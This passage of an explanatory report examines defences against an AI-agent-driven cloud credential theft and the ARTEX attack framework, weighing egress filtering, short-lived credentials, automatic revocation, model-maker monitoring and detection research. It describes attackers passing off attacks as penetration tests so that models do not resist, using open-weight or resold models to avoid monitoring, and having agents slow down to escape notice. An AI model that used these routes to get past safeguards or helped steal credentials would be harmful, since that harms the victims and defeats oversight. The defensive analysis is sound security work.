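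Voice phishing, in which a caller talks an employee into giving access, was the most common way in (23%) in the cloud break-ins that Mandiant investigated in 2025. Stolen credentials accounted for 16% and email phishing for 15%. Stronger logins are relevant to these cases, about 54% of the total, but would not have prevented all of them. Some callers posed as employees and asked the help desk to reset their login settings. Others persuaded staff to approve a malicious application, which could then read the company's data without logging in as anyone.

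Most of the other cases began with a compromised supplier (17%), an insider (14%) or a software flaw (6%), and a security key does little against any of these. Google noted that attackers increasingly used software flaws to get into Google Cloud environments in the second half of 2025. Organisations can defend against such attacks by installing fixes quickly or taking the vulnerable machine off the internet.

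A company can also limit what an intruder can do with an account. If the account in this case had only been able to read one set of files, the attacker would have had nowhere to run the framework. Mandiant recommends giving administrators their powers only for a limited time, so that an intruder who steals an account outside that time can't do much with it.

These measures would have protected the first victim more than the others. An attacker who couldn't get into that company could have tried another one or rented servers. The owners of the third-party credentials had no control over the first victim's cloud security.

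### Watching what leaves the cloud

A cloud machine could not have scanned strangers' systems if its owner had blocked all outgoing traffic except to a list of approved systems. That list can be short, because a machine that runs a website or a database usually contacts only a few other systems, such as a payment service and a source of software updates. Most companies pay more attention to incoming traffic than to outgoing traffic.

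The victim was also better placed than the targets to spot the scan. The agents rotated addresses, so each target received a little traffic from several places, but all of it left through the victim's cloud. There, the victim could have seen machines suddenly contacting large numbers of systems they had never contacted before. CISA tells organisations to look for this kind of departure from a system's normal traffic, and for sudden bursts of activity.

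Other attacks suggest that agents are easy to notice if somebody is looking. Huntress' *ARTEX Intrusions* describes more than 270 commands in an hour, about one every 13 seconds. Mandiant's *AI risk and resilience* (2026) recommends watching for unusual behaviour instead of relying on fixed descriptions of known malware, because some malicious programs now use a model to rewrite themselves.

The blocking rule works only if the intruder can't remove or avoid it. Someone who controls an administrator's account may be able to delete the rule, or start new machines that it doesn't cover. A company can prevent this by setting the rule for the whole organisation and letting very few people change it. Programmers' machines are harder to restrict, since they download code from all over the internet. If the first victim's machines were used for programming, a strict list of allowed sites might have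 stopped its staff from working.

An agent can also slow down to avoid attention, but that would still help the defenders. An attacker scanning at a tenth of the speed would need 60 hours to steal the same number of credentials, and the problem Hultquist described would mostly go away.

### Removing exposed secrets

Programmers sometimes leave keys and passwords in places that outsiders can read, such as a public code collection or a settings file on a web server. Companies can search for these and move them into a vault, a protected store that releases a key only to the program that needs it. They also have to cancel the old key, because even after it is deleted from a file, it may remain in earlier versions of the code or in somebody's copy.

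The FBI repeatedly found this weakness in ARTEX attacks. Agents read administrators' passwords in code that a website sends to every visitor's browser. In one kind of attack, they forged an administrator's token with signing keys that the owner had not replaced. ARTEX is especially good at finding systems that get less attention than a company's main website, such as old services and supplier portals.

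Neglected systems are also the hardest to clean up, because a company can't remove secrets from a server it has forgotten about. Mandiant found that even new AI projects generally have no record of their applications and how those applications depend on each other.

A company that found and removed its exposed secrets beforehand would have protected only its own credentials, so stopping the six-hour theft this way would have required a large share of the targets to do the same. If the agents used software flaws to reach keys that were properly hidden, a search for exposed secrets would have found nothing wrong. Storing keys in a vault would have helped some of those companies, but installing software fixes would have helped more.

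### Making stolen credentials less useful

Companies can also limit the damage from stolen credentials by making credentials expire quickly. If a credential expires within an hour, a criminal who buys it a week later can't use it.

This example uses invented numbers to compare a fast response with credentials that expire quickly. Suppose agents steal 3,000 credentials over six hours, at a steady 500 an hour. Software raises an alert after two hours, when 1,000 have been stolen, and staff take another hour to confirm it and shut the attacker out, by which time the total is 1,500. If nobody responds but each credential expires an hour after its theft, the agents steal all 3,000, but only the 500 taken in the last hour still work at hour six.

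| Defence (invented numbers) | Stolen | Still working at hour six |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| Containment at hour three | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| Expiry one hour after theft | 3,000 | 500 |
| Both | 1,500 | 0 |

Expiry limits the damage more than containment does here, even though it doesn't prevent any thefts, and it works without anyone noticing the attack. The example also slightly understates its benefit, because a token that lasts an hour is usually partway through that hour when somebody steals it. If the thefts fall at random points in the tokens' lives, only about 250 would still work at hour six.

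The example understates how much containment could help if the agents spent part of the time planning and building their software. If that took two hours, the alert at hour two would come before the first theft. The agents would then steal 750 credentials an hour over the remaining four hours, and containment at hour three would limit the loss to 750. But there would be less to notice during the first two hours, because the attacks would not have started.

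Even if a credential expires after an hour, an attacker who tests and uses it immediately could copy a customer database long before then. According to the FBI, ARTEX takes less than a second to check what a stolen Microsoft cloud credential can do. The agents might also return to the same server and take the replacement, or find the longer-lasting key that a program uses to request new tokens. Expiry works best against thieves who sell the credentials they steal, and nobody has said whether this attacker sold any.

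The damage also depends on how much each credential opens. A key that can only add entries to one log is of little use to a thief, even if it never expires. By contrast, an attack on customers of ConnectWise's cloud backup service, which the FBI links to ARTEX, gave access to more than 2,250 downstream customer accounts. In 2025, Mandiant investigated a similar problem, in which a group stole tokens from one online service, used them to enter its customers' systems, and searched the customers' code for more keys.

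Narrow, short-lived credentials take work to introduce. Old software may accept only a permanent password, and a program that fails to renew its token in time stops working. A company that can't replace all its credentials would do well to start with those that give the most access.

### Cancelling credentials automatically

A service can also cancel a credential as soon as it detects signs of theft, without waiting for a person. GitHub, for example, cancels its own access tokens when it finds them in public code. Other signs include someone using a key from an unfamiliar country or starting to request every file in an account.

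In the six-hour theft, the services that issued the stolen credentials would have needed a sign that they had been stolen before cancelling them automatically. The theft itself may not have given one, since copying a credential from a badly protected server doesn't involve the service that issued it. The service would see something only when the thief tried to use the credential. If the agents tested credentials as they went, automatic cancellation could have made many of the credentials useless within minutes. If the attacker kept them for later, cancellation would have had to wait until someone tried them.

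False alarms are the main drawback. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a service watches one million keys and its software wrongly flags one in 1,000 each day. It would cancel 1,000 legitimate keys a day, most of them on days when nobody had stolen anything. Any of those cancellations might stop an online shop from taking payments or take down a hospital's booking system.

As a less drastic measure, CISA recommends that organisations name the people who may act during an attack, and approve and test the actions in advance. A person still decides whether the alert is real, but doesn't need to get a manager's approval before taking a system offline. In the example above, cutting the response from an hour to ten minutes would have saved about 420 credentials.

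Britain's National Cyber Security Centre argues in *One does not simply defend agentically* that defenders can gain a lot from AI but can't use it in the same way as attackers. The post quotes the security researcher Halvar Flake's remark that attackers' problems are technical and defenders' problems are political. A company's agent could crash the company's own server and do the same damage as an attacker, so people there have to agree beforehand on what the agent may touch. Attackers don't need that agreement, because a criminal whose agent crashes a stranger's server has lost only one target among thousands.

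### Monitoring by the chatbot's maker

If the attacker used a commercial chatbot, its maker could have refused the request, or noticed the misuse and closed the account. This would have stopped the theft earlier than any other measure, because the attacker used the chatbot from the planning stage on.

Makers do catch attackers this way, as Anthropic did with the 2025 spying campaign. But Anthropic took about ten days to deal with that campaign, which would have been far too slow here. The maker would have had to recognise the attack within an hour or two, from requests that look much like those of a security tester with permission to scan.

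Once the chatbot had built the scanner, the scanner might have kept running without it. Closing the account at hour three would have ended the chatbot's repairs, but programs already running on the victim's machines could have kept copying credentials until something broke.

An attacker can also avoid the model's maker by using a model with published weights. Such a model runs on any sufficiently powerful computer, including a stolen one, and nobody else sees the prompts. The suspected China-linked group UNC6508 appears to have done this. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports the NCSC's view that attacks have become cheaper largely because attack frameworks are easy to get and work with cheap open models or with access from illegal resellers. A reseller's customers share its accounts, so the maker may not know who is using the model.

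Attackers seem to choose models partly for their lack of safeguards. The FBI reports that DeepSeek's cheaper models dominate on the ARTEX installations that researchers have examined. They cost little, are capable enough, and do not noticeably resist when a user describes the attack as a penetration test. If one company monitors its models more strictly, some criminals may therefore switch to another company's model. Stricter monitoring could still be worthwhile if that other model is worse at fixing its own mistakes.

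Withdrawing an attack tool has done even less. ARTEX's developer removed it from GitHub on 8 October 2026, after reports of abuse, but copies and a paid version remained available. The Hacker News' *ARTEX Was Taken Down But 7,596 New Consoles Showed Up Anyway* (2026) reports that researchers found 8,427 ARTEX control panels exposed to the internet, about 90% of which first appeared after the removal. The researchers counted network addresses, so they may have counted a panel more than once if it moved. Some panels may also belong to legitimate testers, but the removal clearly didn't stop the tool from spreading.

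### Official guidance since the theft

On 30 October 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group and Mandiant published guidance on defending against ARTEX and similar frameworks. They described it as remediation guidance for "machine-speed intrusions".

The guidance was a response to attacks that came after the six-hour theft. The theft took place between April and June 2026, and the developer of ARTEX first released it in July, so the attacker can't have used the public version. But in both the theft and the later attacks, several agents carried out most of the operation after a person set the goal.

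CISA's alert of 30 November lists Google's guidance as a resource, along with advice from the FBI, Microsoft, and the British and Canadian governments. By then the agency had dealt with numerous attacks that used such frameworks, including some on federal agencies. It found that the frameworks let attackers work faster and try more organisations and routes, but don't change their techniques or the flaws they use. According to Martin, the NCSC likewise wrote that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel".

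This is fairly good news for defenders, because it means that familiar precautions still work against agents. The FBI alert provides some direct evidence. In at least one ARTEX intrusion, the agents tried several ways of moving from a compromised machine to the servers that control a Windows network, and endpoint protection (security software on the individual machines) blocked them. But ARTEX also listed which Windows machines lacked one such product, so if a company protects most of its machines, an agent may target the rest.

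CISA also advises companies to send their logs to a separate, protected system and to practise preserving evidence. These steps would have made it easier to find out whose credentials the agents took and warn the owners while some of the credentials still worked, though neither would have stopped the theft.

### Research on detecting attacking agents

Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026), most of whom work at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, argue that governments and companies should prioritise detecting attacking agents. They expect detection to be difficult because agents can vary their behaviour, so a description of one attack may not match the next. Attackers can also spread their requests over several models and companies, and attack so many targets at once that the people who sort alerts can't keep up.

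The researchers nonetheless write that even modest improvements in detection could sharply reduce attackers' chances. This is plausible for attacks with many steps. Suppose an attack has ten steps, and defenders have a 10% chance of noticing each one. The attacker's chance of going unnoticed is 0.9^10, or about 35%. If the chance of noticing each step rises to 20%, the attacker's chance falls to 0.8^10, or about 11%. These detection rates are invented, and the calculation treats the steps as independent. That favors the defenders, because an agent that avoids one alarm may well know how to avoid the others. Defenders also have to act on what they notice before the attack ends.

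The 12 recommendations from Mittelsteadt and colleagues cover five mechanisms, including the agent honeypot, a decoy system built to attract AI attackers and record what they do. Honeypots seem particularly well suited to mass harvesting, because agents that scan widely and copy whatever they find are likely to hit a decoy. No honest user has a reason to log in with a fake key from a decoy, so if the agents had found one and tried it, the login could have revealed the theft while it was still going on. Mittelsteadt and colleagues want public money for research on such decoys, and want those who already run ordinary honeypots to start collecting data on agents.

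They also propose using AI to sort alerts, which would shorten the slowest part of many responses. Security teams have begun to use AI for related work. Mandiant describes teams that ask a model to review a month or more of closed cases for a common cause that nobody spotted at the time.

Agent IDs would probably have helped less in this case. These are digital credentials that an agent would present when it contacts critical infrastructure, such as a power company, so that the operator can check and record who is responsible for the agent. A criminal's agent wouldn't present a truthful ID. An agent without an ID would stand out, but only at organisations that require one, and there is no sign that the theft involved critical infrastructure.

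The last two mechanisms are a common format for alerts about agents and an international exchange through which AI companies, cloud providers and others would share those alerts. In this theft, the cloud provider could in principle see the outgoing traffic, the chatbot's maker could see the prompts if the model ran on its servers, and each target could see part of a scan. None of them had much reason for alarm on its own. An exchange could have combined what they saw, but only if the members' systems sent and matched alerts automatically, because an email read the next morning would have come too late.
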